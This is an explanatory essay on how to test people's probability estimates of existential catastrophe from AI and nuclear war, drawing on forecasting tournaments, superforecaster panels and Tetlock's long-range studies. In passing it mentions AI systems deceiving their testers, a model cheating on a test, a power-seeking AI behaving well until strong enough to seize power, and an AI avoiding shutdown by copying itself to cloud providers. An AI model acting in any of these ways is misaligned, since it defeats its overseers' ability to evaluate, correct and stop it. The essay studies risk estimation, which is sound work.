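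Opponents who work together often change their beliefs little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars from many such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues invited readers to look for better cruxes. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) examines one candidate. Some economic models predict that if AI agents take over AI research, they could fit many years of progress into months. A sceptic who expects slow change in the world and a worried expert who expects rapid change should give such an acceleration very different probabilities.

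### Did people change their minds as they had said?

The most useful check on a hypothetical test is to wait for the event and ask for the estimate again. Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030. Those on the conditional trees study's shorter list resolve between 2030 and 2070, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their participants again as the outcomes become known. If Gita said that a quiet decade would lower her estimate to 2.5%, but the decade is quiet and her estimate is still 5% in 2030, her first answers were wrong about how she responds to evidence.

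Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in the conditional trees study roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction from AI, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. Under the 1-in-*x* limit, each forecaster could have assigned a probability of up to about 25% to a rise that large, so two out of seven isn't suspicious. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the two had responded to events or to thinking through sixteen combinations of them. Nobody can say whether these updates were the right size without a prediction that ties a particular event to a particular change.

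The wording of the event matters as much as the wording of the catastrophe. Carlsmith left "scary smart" to his readers' judgement. OpenAI had released GPT-6 by September 2026, but a reader who wrote down numbers in 2023 for a "scary smart" GPT-6 can avoid being held to them by deciding that the model doesn't fit that description. Even the careful definition of METR's test left room for argument. One reader asked whether avoiding shutdown meant only keeping spare copies with several cloud companies, or something much harder, such as breaking into secure computing centres.

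In another example, a commenter in an online discussion promised to lower their estimate below 1% if AI could write non-trivial papers in mathematics and physics and everyone was still alive six months later. AI systems have since proved new theorems. But another commenter had already pointed out that "non-trivial" was vague, and without a clear threshold nobody can say when the six months began.

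The size of the promised change is also suspicious. Suppose the commenter started at 10%. For six months of survival to lower that to 1%, survival has to be 11 times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Survival is certain if no catastrophe is coming, so it can have only a 9% chance if one is. The commenter would have to believe that if AI is going to kill everyone, there is a 91% chance that it does so within six months of writing its first good physics paper. Another participant objected that surviving would rule out only the fastest disasters.

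### When someone can't name an event

If someone says that no event they can foresee would change their estimate, there is reason to suspect that the estimate is only a feeling, especially if they have thought about the subject for years. Interviewees in the conditional trees study grasped the method in about ten minutes, and most found several events that would change their estimates within the hour.

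Being able to name an event proves less. Ben, who chose 10% because it felt right, can say that there is a 20% chance of a major AI disaster by 2035 and that such a disaster would raise his estimate to 50%. The interviewer points out that 20% of 50% is already 10%, so Ben's estimate would have to fall to zero if there is no disaster. Ben doesn't believe that, and lowers the chance of a disaster to 5%. His answers are now consistent, but he chose the 5% to keep his original estimate. If the interviewer asks about the same event a month later without showing Ben his first answers, he may well give different ones.

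A person can also have a good reason to refuse. Someone whose estimate is 0.01% may mean that no likely event would raise it above 1%, though several could double it. The interviewer should ask her about multiples instead of percentage points. Someone else may expect many small pieces of news to change her mind gradually. She can describe two versions of 2030, one that would double her estimate and one that would halve it, and say how likely each is.

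A third person may think that the catastrophe would come without warning. Drivers seldom know that they are about to crash until a moment before, and a power-seeking AI system might behave well until it was strong enough to take power. She can consistently say that good behaviour by AI systems would hardly reassure her, but then she can't treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for her view if she also thought it fairly likely. Gita, for example, had a 20% chance of raising her estimate to 15%, so she had to lower it to 2.5% otherwise. Carlsmith recalls a worried researcher who said that experiments could make him more concerned but only theoretical arguments could comfort him, which no consistent set of probabilities allows.

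Finally, a person's estimate may rest on things that have already happened. In the adversarial collaboration, many of the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Few events before 2030 would bear on either claim. To find out how much the estimate depends on either claim, an interviewer has to ask what the estimate would be if that history had been different.

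## Testing an estimate by changing the evidence behind it

In a *counterfactual test*, a person says what their estimate would be if some of the evidence for it had been absent or different. The evidence concerns things that have already happened, so the test suits a sceptic whose low estimate is based on centuries of slow change. There are four ways to run one, and researchers have tried only some of them on existential risk.

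| What the interviewer does | Example question | Worrying answer | Use on existential risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the evidence | "What would you say if you had never seen this study?" | The same number, although she called the study a main reason | Only rough versions |
| Reverses it | "What if the study had found the opposite?" | The same number, or a change in the same direction | None known; borrowed from psychology |
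| Moves the argument | "What would you have concluded about nuclear war in 1950 by the same reasoning?" | Near-certain disaster, and no reason why AI is different | Informal debate |
| Changes a quantity | "What if the war had to kill 800 million people instead of 10 million?" | The same number | Yes, as a by-product of surveys |

### Removing a piece of evidence

Jonas puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 10%. He says that one of his main reasons is a study in which AI systems deceived the people testing them. The interviewer asks what he would say if he had never read it, and he answers 8%. The two estimates imply a likelihood ratio of

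(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 1.3.

Jonas is treating the result as only about 1.3 times as probable when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. Eight percentage points of his 10% estimate came from elsewhere, so the interviewer should ask what they are based on.

The rest of Jonas's estimate may also have come from evidence. Suppose he can name nine other findings, each as strong as this one and independent of the rest. Removing all ten would divide his odds by nearly 12 and leave him at about 1%. In that case, his original estimate rests almost entirely on evidence, even though no single finding changes it much. But if he removes every finding he can name and is still at 7%, he hasn't explained that 7%.

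Findings that overlap have to be removed together. If two studies report the same behaviour, removing only one may not change the estimate, because the other still supports the same conclusion.

The interviewer also has to say whether Jonas should imagine that he never read the study or that AI systems never deceived their testers. In the first case, the systems would still deceive their testers without his knowing it, while the second would be good news. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) had to make a similar distinction when they asked nuclear experts about policies in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* An arms treaty between the United States and Russia might lower a forecaster's estimate because it limits weapons, or because signing it shows that relations have improved. The researchers told participants to count only the first effect.

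The 2022 tournament (often called the XPT) suggests which evidence to remove when testing estimates of nuclear risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that participants with higher forecasts tended to give more weight to the near misses of the Cold War. An interviewer could ask them to suppose that the false alarms and the Cuban missile crisis had never happened. Participants also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Someone who thinks extinction would come through nuclear winter should lower her extinction estimate a lot if asked to set aside the climate models, but hardly change her estimate of the chance of a war that kills 10 million people.

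The closest experiments on existential risk add evidence instead of removing it. Field randomly assigned researchers one of four passages about AI, and Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience before and after a talk. Adding evidence is easier because participants don't have to pretend not to know something.

### Reversing the evidence

The interviewer then asks Jonas what his estimate would be if the study had found no deception. Under the weighted-average rule, his estimates after the two possible results, weighted by how likely he thought each result was, must average to his original 8%. If he had thought the study was 60% likely to find deception, finding none should lower his estimate to 5%, because 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%.

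Jonas might say instead that the opposite result would also have raised his estimate, because it would mean the systems were hiding their deception well. But if either result would have raised his estimate, it should have been higher before he read the study.

Different people can reasonably interpret the same event in opposite ways. Williams and colleagues asked participants how their estimates of nuclear catastrophe would change if a nuclear weapon went off by accident before 2030. About half of the experts would raise their estimates, while roughly 15% of participants would lower theirs, because an accident might frighten governments into taking more care. But one person can't consistently say that both an accident and the absence of one would lower her estimate. The researchers dropped answers like this, along with answers that contradicted the participant's written reasons. This removed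 under 5% of forecasts, but 50 of the 151 participants lost at least one. The two surveys took the median participant nine hours, so an occasional mistake doesn't show that a forecaster was careless.

The reversal test comes from research on how people judge evidence they dislike. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on capital punishment two studies of whether it deters murder. Students normally find fault with the study that contradicts them and end up more convinced of their view. It helped to tell them to ask whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite, but not to tell them to be objective. The same instruction might help people who read research on AI risk, but nobody appears to have tested this.

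### Moving the argument to another time or hazard

Many arguments for a high risk from AI share a general form: rivals are racing to build a powerful technology, institutions adapt slowly, and one failure could be irreversible. In 1950, someone could have made the same argument about nuclear weapons. Around that time the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways, none of which came about: the end of human life, a return to barbarism by a much smaller population, or a single world government that controlled all the major weapons.

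Suppose Kavita admits that her reasoning about AI would have led her to give nuclear catastrophe a 50% chance by 2000. The peaceful outcome counts against her reasoning, but only moderately. If we had thought it equally likely that she was right and that the true risk was 2%, we should now give her about a 34% chance of having been right. The world may also have been lucky, or people's fear of nuclear war may have helped to prevent it. And if everyone had died, nobody would be here to run the test, so the arguments that we can check this way are all ones that didn't end in extinction. (Russell's barbarism, at least, would have left witnesses.)

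Kavita can keep her estimate if she can name a difference that matters. For example, a bomb doesn't make plans, and after 1945 every leader had seen what one could do to a city. The interviewer can then ask how much her estimate depends on that difference.

Sceptics should take the same test. Someone who argues that the world changes slowly and that predictions of disaster usually fail would have given a tiny probability in 1938 to one bomb destroying a city within seven years. She needs to explain why her argument is more reliable for AI.

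### Changing the size of the disaster

*Scope insensitivity* is the tendency to give much the same answer whatever the size of what is being judged. In the standard example, described in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter on cognitive biases, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

This test needs more care when applied to probabilities. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills at least 10 million, so the larger death toll can't be more probable than the smaller one, but it needn't be 80 times less probable. How much less probable it is depends on what share of wars that kill 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million.

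The 2022 tournament and the survey of college graduates that accompanied it asked about nuclear disasters of three sizes by the end of 2030.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | College graduates |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people in one event | 4% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 0.5% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.001% | 1% |

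The superforecasters' medians imply that one in eight disasters of the first size would grow to the second, and that one in 500 disasters of the second size would end in extinction. These ratios are approximate because only 37 superforecasters answered the first question, while 88 answered the others. The graduates' medians imply that if a single weapon kills 1,000 people, there is about a one in seven chance that almost nobody on Earth survives. That is hard to justify. More likely, many of the graduates answered each frightening question with a fairly small number.

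The answers for different deadlines show a similar difference. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters gave 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, which is an average of 0.05% to 0.07% a year for each deadline. The graduates gave 4%, 6% and 10%. Taken literally, their answers imply a yearly risk of about 0.5% until 2030 and about 0.1% after that. Some may have believed this, because Russia had just invaded Ukraine, but many probably paid little attention to the date.

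The superforecasters' own answers about extinction are harder to interpret. They were 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.074%, so the implied chance that a nuclear catastrophe ends in extinction rises from 0.2% by 2030 to nearly 2% by 2100. The rise could reflect a real belief, since the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the superforecasters expected more nuclear proliferation than the experts did, and larger arsenals would make extinction easier. It could also come from the difficulty of choosing between tiny numbers.

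Williams and colleagues' 2024 study makes another comparison possible, because it used a much lower death toll.

| Deaths required | Year of survey | Deadline | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million | 2024 | 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Over 10% of humanity, about 800 million | 2022 | 2050 | 3.4% | 1.83% |

(Some accounts give the superforecasters' figure for the larger war as 0.01%, but that was their median for extinction by 2050.)

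The superforecasters in 2022 gave nearly twice the probability to a war that had to kill 80 times as many people. Their later deadline explains part of this. At a constant yearly risk, their 1.83% becomes about 1.3% over the period the 2024 study covered, which is still above that study's 1%. The two groups were different, and the first answered soon after the invasion of Ukraine, so the results don't show that any individual was inconsistent. But the much higher death toll should have made the 2022 estimate noticeably lower.

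The experts did give the larger war a lower probability. Adjusted in the same way, their 3.4% becomes 2.5%, half of what the 2024 experts gave to the smaller one. But half may still be too high. If a catastrophe happened, the typical expert in 2024 gave about a 15% chance that its main cause would be a conflict between India and Pakistan, and about 20% that it would be a conflict on the Korean Peninsula. Suppose neither of these could kill 800 million people. The other wars that kill 10 million then have a probability of about 3.3%, and three-quarters of them would have to go on to kill 800 million for the larger war to have a probability of 2.5%. An expert could believe this if she thinks that nuclear wars between great powers are nearly impossible to stop, or that nuclear winter would be severe.

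A direct test would randomly assign each respondent in a single survey to one of the two death tolls. A respondent who sees both questions will probably lower her second answer because she can tell that she is supposed to.

### People who worry about every hazard

In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute calls these estimates highly correlated. Checking for this correlation resembles the test of moving an argument to another hazard, except that it compares people. Evidence about how AI systems behave has little bearing on the risk of nuclear war, so if participants had relied only on evidence specific to each hazard, their estimates for AI wouldn't help us much to guess their estimates for nuclear war.

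One explanation is that people are reporting a general mood, as Ben does when he chooses 10% to match his unease. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed giving participants a personality test, because anxious people may start by assuming that the world is dangerous. People's habits with numbers could have the same effect. If two people think every hazard on the list is "very unlikely", one may write 3% each time and the other 0.01%.

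But the estimates could also rise and fall together for good reasons. Karger suggested to 80,000 Hours that participants may differ in how fragile they think the world is and in whether they expect regulators to respond well. Someone who thinks governments handle new dangers badly should worry more about both AI and pathogens. The tournament's definition of extinction also makes each estimate depend on whether small groups of survivors could hold out and rebuild.

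The hazards can also cause each other. AI might help somebody design a pathogen, and a war between great powers might speed up AI development. In the later project that brought together sceptics and worried experts, a war between major powers that started by 2030 and lasted at least a year was one of the events that would most change the worried group's estimates of AI risk. Karger thought this might be because such a war would increase investment in AI, which could raise biological risk.

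A few extra questions could help separate these explanations. The interviewer could ask for the probability that a large asteroid will hit the Earth by 2100, which has nothing to do with governments or technology. If people who are worried about AI also give high answers to this, their mood or their habits in using numbers are probably affecting their estimates. She could ask how likely humanity would be to recover if half of it died, which would reveal how fragile people think humanity is. And she could ask for the risk from AI excluding any route through pathogens or war. If the correlation shrinks a lot, shared causes explain much of it.

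The correlation is no argument for the lower estimates, either. Someone who gives 0.01% to every hazard may be reporting a calm temperament.

### How imagining an alternative makes it seem likelier

Counterfactual tests require people to imagine a different world, and imagining it in detail can make it seem more probable. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found this effect in experiments they reported in 2001 in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*.

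One experiment concerned the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which ended peacefully. Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to go through the crisis day by day and judge how likely a peaceful ending was at each point. They also asked how likely a more violent ending was. The two answers for any day should add up to 100%.

Some of the experts judged the violent endings as a single category. Others first divided them up by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread, whether it killed more than 100 people, and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The second group gave the violent endings higher probabilities, and their answers for peace and violence added up to more than 100%. Suppose an expert gives peace a 70% chance on a certain day, which leaves 30% for violence. She then gives 15% to a small clash in the Caribbean, 12% to a larger one, 10% to a conventional war elsewhere and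 8% to a nuclear war, for a total of 45%.

Support theory predicts this, and doctors did the same with diagnoses. The experiment goes further by showing that experts do it even for events they know didn't happen.

The exercise could still have moved some experts in the right direction. People tend to think whatever happened was bound to happen, and picturing the alternatives can correct this. Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts who firmly believed a general theory, such as that nuclear deterrence works, were reluctant to accept that the crisis could easily have ended in war, especially if they disliked uncertainty. An expert can err by explaining the alternatives away or by imagining them too vividly. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported that flexible thinkers, who were generally the better forecasters, were more prone to the second error, so a good forecasting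 record may be little protection against it.

This matters for nuclear forecasts because some participants in the 2022 tournament started from particular scenarios, most often one in which Russia used nuclear weapons after a defeat in Ukraine. An interviewer can limit the effect by asking for a probability before she asks the respondent to imagine a scenario. She can also list the peaceful endings in as much detail as the violent ones and have the respondent make all the probabilities add up to 100%.

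### What people can't forget

Having read the study, Jonas can't really say what he would believe if he hadn't. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it supposedly ended, giving different people different endings. He then asked them to estimate the probability of each ending as if they hadn't been told. They still gave a higher probability to the ending he had told them.

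If Jonas is like them, his 8% is too close to his 10%, and the study changed his estimate by more than a ratio of 1.3. An old record would be better evidence than his memory. If he wrote down 4% a week before he read the study, the ratio is about 2.7, provided nothing else changed his mind that week. A developer can avoid this problem with a language model by training it without the evidence, as Kauk proposed doing with published risk estimates.

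The reversal test has a different weakness, because Jonas has to predict his own reaction to a result he never saw, and there is little reason to trust such predictions. In the conditional trees study, superforecasters' ratings of the same events for 2030 hardly agreed from one round to the next. Williams and colleagues also asked participants how events before 2030 would change their estimates, but it will be years before anyone can compare most of those answers with how the estimates actually change.

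A quicker check uses a study that Jonas hasn't read. The interviewer describes its method but not its result, and Jonas says how each possible result would change his estimate. Then she shows him the result and asks for his estimate again. If he said a bad result would raise his estimate from 10% to 15%, but he sees a bad result and says 10.5%, his other answers about how evidence affects him deserve less trust.

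### When a feeling is evidence

A person can fail these tests and still have good evidence. Someone who has worked with AI systems for ten years has made thousands of small observations that she can't list. The removal test can't detect their influence, because the interviewer can't ask her to set aside an observation that neither of them can name. Her feeling about the risk may be the best summary of what she has seen.

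Whether to trust an expert's probability depends on whether she has had a chance to learn. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, reviewed studies of how well experts' probabilities match the facts. Weather forecasters in the United States did best. For some kinds of weather, their judgements were more accurate than the statistical methods available at the time. They have plenty of data, make forecasts constantly, and soon find out whether they were right. Experts also did well in horse racing and bridge, where the rules stay the same and the outcome comes quickly, but clinical psychologists did poorly.

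Feedback helps only if people pay attention to it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better than anyone else at judging how often certain hands come up. Feedback can also mislead. A waiter who expects some customers to tip badly may serve them badly, and their poor tips then seem to confirm his expectation.

People who estimate existential risks don't get this feedback. A nuclear analyst has seen decades without a nuclear war, but she would probably have seen the same whether the yearly risk was 0.05% or 0.5%. The waiter's problem also applies, because a warning can lead governments to prevent the disaster. If the disaster never comes, nobody can tell whether the warning was mistaken or helped prevent it. A weather forecaster doesn't have this difficulty, because her forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

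Wright and colleagues think that when people can't learn from outcomes, the most an analyst can do is make sure that their probabilities are consistent with each other. Wright and colleagues note that consistent probabilities can still be wrong, just as a ruler that is a centimetre short gives the same wrong answer every time. In two of their own studies, people whose probabilities were more consistent were no better calibrated. They also looked at nine comparisons of expert and public judgments of how dangerous various hazards are, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

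The conditions hold for some parts of the question, though. An AI researcher finds out within days whether a training method worked or a model cheated on a test. Her colleagues should take it seriously if she has a bad feeling about how the next model will behave, as long as that model resembles the ones she learned from. But her 10% estimate for extinction also depends on how governments would respond, whether people could regain control, and who would survive, and she has had no more practice judging those things than anyone else.

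## Checking forecasters against what has happened

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but most people who make one have also made forecasts about the next few years. Researchers can sort forecasters by their accuracy on those short-range questions and see whether the more accurate ones hold different views of the long-range risk. If the best quarter of forecasters put extinction at 0.5% and the worst quarter put it at 5%, we would have a reason to lean towards the lower figure.

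This reasoning assumes that skill at forecasting years ahead carries over to forecasting decades ahead. Most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the US intelligence tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the launch paper for a Forecasting Research Institute panel surveyed since June 2025. The others did well on a public forecasting website. Both sets of questions were mostly about geopolitics.

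### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had known answers. These were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in all, presumably because many of the original 59 asked about several dates.

AI did much better than either group expected.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
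|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in AI, so the real figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result.

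Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and here the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million.

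The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A different mix of AI and climate questions might have favoured either the experts or the superforecasters.

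Both groups beat a sample of the educated public, whose average score was about level with the bottom 3% of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

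These rules are no help with extinction, since the no-change rule always gives it a probability of zero.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens a popular argument for the superforecasters' low estimates, which is that people who predict well see less danger. It also doesn't support the higher estimates of the more worried participants.

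However, we can't learn much about who has the best judgement from 38 questions of this kind. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to a bioweapons attack and another gives 3%, and the attack doesn't happen. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.0008. On the Olympiad question, the scores of someone who answered 2.3% and someone who answered 8.6% differ by 0.119, about 150 times as much. A few surprises can therefore determine who counts as accurate, and luck plays a large part in who predicts them.

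Luck also hides real correlations. If lasting skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of −0.3 between skill and estimates of risk will show up as about −0.15. With 169 participants, a test for statistical significance would miss a correlation that small about half the time.

People who were worried about AI and people who weren't made very similar near-term predictions, so even a perfect measure of short-range accuracy might not have shown which group was right about 2100. If two people give an outcome the same probability, they get the same accuracy score whether or not it happens.

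Among the educated public, people with more accurate near-term forecasts tended to give lower risks of extinction. This may be because better judgement leads to lower estimates, or because some people habitually give low probabilities. Such people would score well on a list full of unlikely events that didn't happen, and would give a low probability of extinction whether or not they had thought about it.

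More questions resolve in 2030, and some may separate the groups better. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### More recent forecasts about AI

People who made forecasts after 2022 had seen ChatGPT, but most still expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

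Todd himself joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

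Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a coding test on which the best AI score was 72% when people made their forecasts. Some expected about 90% by the end of 2025, because scores often rise quickly at that stage, but the best score reached only about 80%. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

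A sceptic who gave a low risk because she thought AI would advance slowly has lost one of her reasons. Another sceptic may have expected capable AI but thought it would change the world slowly, and the economic results so far give him little reason to reconsider. The 2022 superforecasters' median for extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1% when the organisers asked them to assume AGI by 2070. Being wrong about the speed of AI therefore explains only part of their disagreement with the AI experts, whose median was 3%.

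### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

To test whether people can forecast decades ahead, researchers need old forecasts precise enough to score, but few exist. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Without a definition of "reliable", nobody can say whether it came true.

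In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored long-range forecasts from Tetlock's earlier research. In 1988 he had asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put the same kind of question to 34 people and added 40 questions about whether countries would break up or their borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

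The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "known frequency" rule assigns every case a probability equal to the rate at which such events turned out to happen. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Predict no change | Known frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
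| Nuclear powers | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear powers | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

People were less accurate the further ahead they forecast, but they still beat both rules at 25 years. On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly more accurate than the non-specialists. Looking 25 years ahead, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% in cases where a country did become a declared nuclear power and 9% in cases where it didn't. The non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away from doing so. India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

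Only those three countries changed status, so the specialists' success in spotting new nuclear powers rests on very few events. The main statistical test also counts each country separately at 5, 10 and 25 years, although someone who is right about Pakistan at one date will probably be right at the others. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. Tetlock and his co-authors suggest that this is because well-understood science determines the conditions for building a bomb, but not those for a change of borders.

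The forecasters also had an easier task than someone estimating the risk of extinction. The researchers deliberately chose variables that change slowly, in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. A country needs years to build a nuclear bomb, and outsiders can usually see signs of its programme. Most borders don't move, so a forecaster can start from the present and look for the few exceptions. Tetlock and colleagues accept that they asked easy questions "in a placid period of history". Someone estimating the risk from AI has no list of similar cases with known outcomes, and the technology can change a lot within a year.

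The 1997 group also gave probabilities that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is closer to an existential risk.

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores so far. But the two groups gave almost the same answers as each other for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group was more accurate doesn't help us choose a long-range estimate. People's general theories mattered much more than which group they belonged to. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities for the next century than those who thought it was robust, with a correlation of 0.77.

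The specialists would also have lost their lead if a nuclear war had started before 2007. Their average Brier score for the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

### How much people in the same group disagree

A group's median can hide wide disagreement among its members. In the 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. About half of their answers cluster near zero on an ordinary percentage chart, but a later reanalysis plotted the answers on a logarithmic scale, which made the differences within that cluster visible. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest.

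Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% was by far the lowest in the table of answers to Carlsmith's six steps, but it would not have put him among the most sceptical tenth of these superforecasters. To move from his estimate to the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, a person would need evidence about 19,000 times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. In the conditional trees study, the most alarming event in the table multiplied the average estimate by only 23.

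Other groups disagreed less, but still widely. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Estimates from the 15 experts on existential risk in general mostly differed by factors of 10 to 100. Small groups are less likely to include someone with an extreme view, which may partly explain why these groups disagreed less. People who work on existential risk in general may also disagree less because they have read the same arguments.

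Answers about AI were usually more spread out than answers about nuclear war. The AI experts' answers for 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude, a wider spread than their answers for 2100. Two people who agree that AI will probably become dangerous this century can differ enormously about 2030 if one expects the danger in the 2020s and the other in the 2050s. The experts may also find it hard to choose between tiny numbers, and the plot isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

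Discussion doesn't always bring a group's forecasts closer together. During the tournament, participants estimated the probability that Bostrom would affirm by certain years that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 42% over the tournament, while that of the experts' estimates rose by 207%. The experts may have moved apart as a group, or one person could have caused most of the increase. For example, if 19 of 20 experts give probabilities with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the last one moves from their average to 60 points above it, the standard deviation for all 20 rises from about 5 points to 14.

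### Asking the same panel again

The institute's panel on AI provides a larger test of how stable such judgements are. In the summer of 2025, panellists forecast how high AI would reach by 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, dividing 100% probability among the levels. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, while level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated the question about nine months later.

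| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The comparison for experts and superforecasters covers the 264 people who answered both times. This matters because a panel's average can change when different people answer, even if nobody has changed their mind, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* points out.

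Over nine months, 74% of the 264 stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The answers are less stable than the 74% suggests, because one level is a large difference when the group averages all lay between 7 and 8.1. About 40 people made large increases and about 29 made large cuts, even though AI progress had mostly exceeded expectations. Some of the 29 may have had good reasons, but many of the changes in both directions were probably noise. The question is also about how much AI will matter, so a person can raise that forecast without becoming more worried about extinction.

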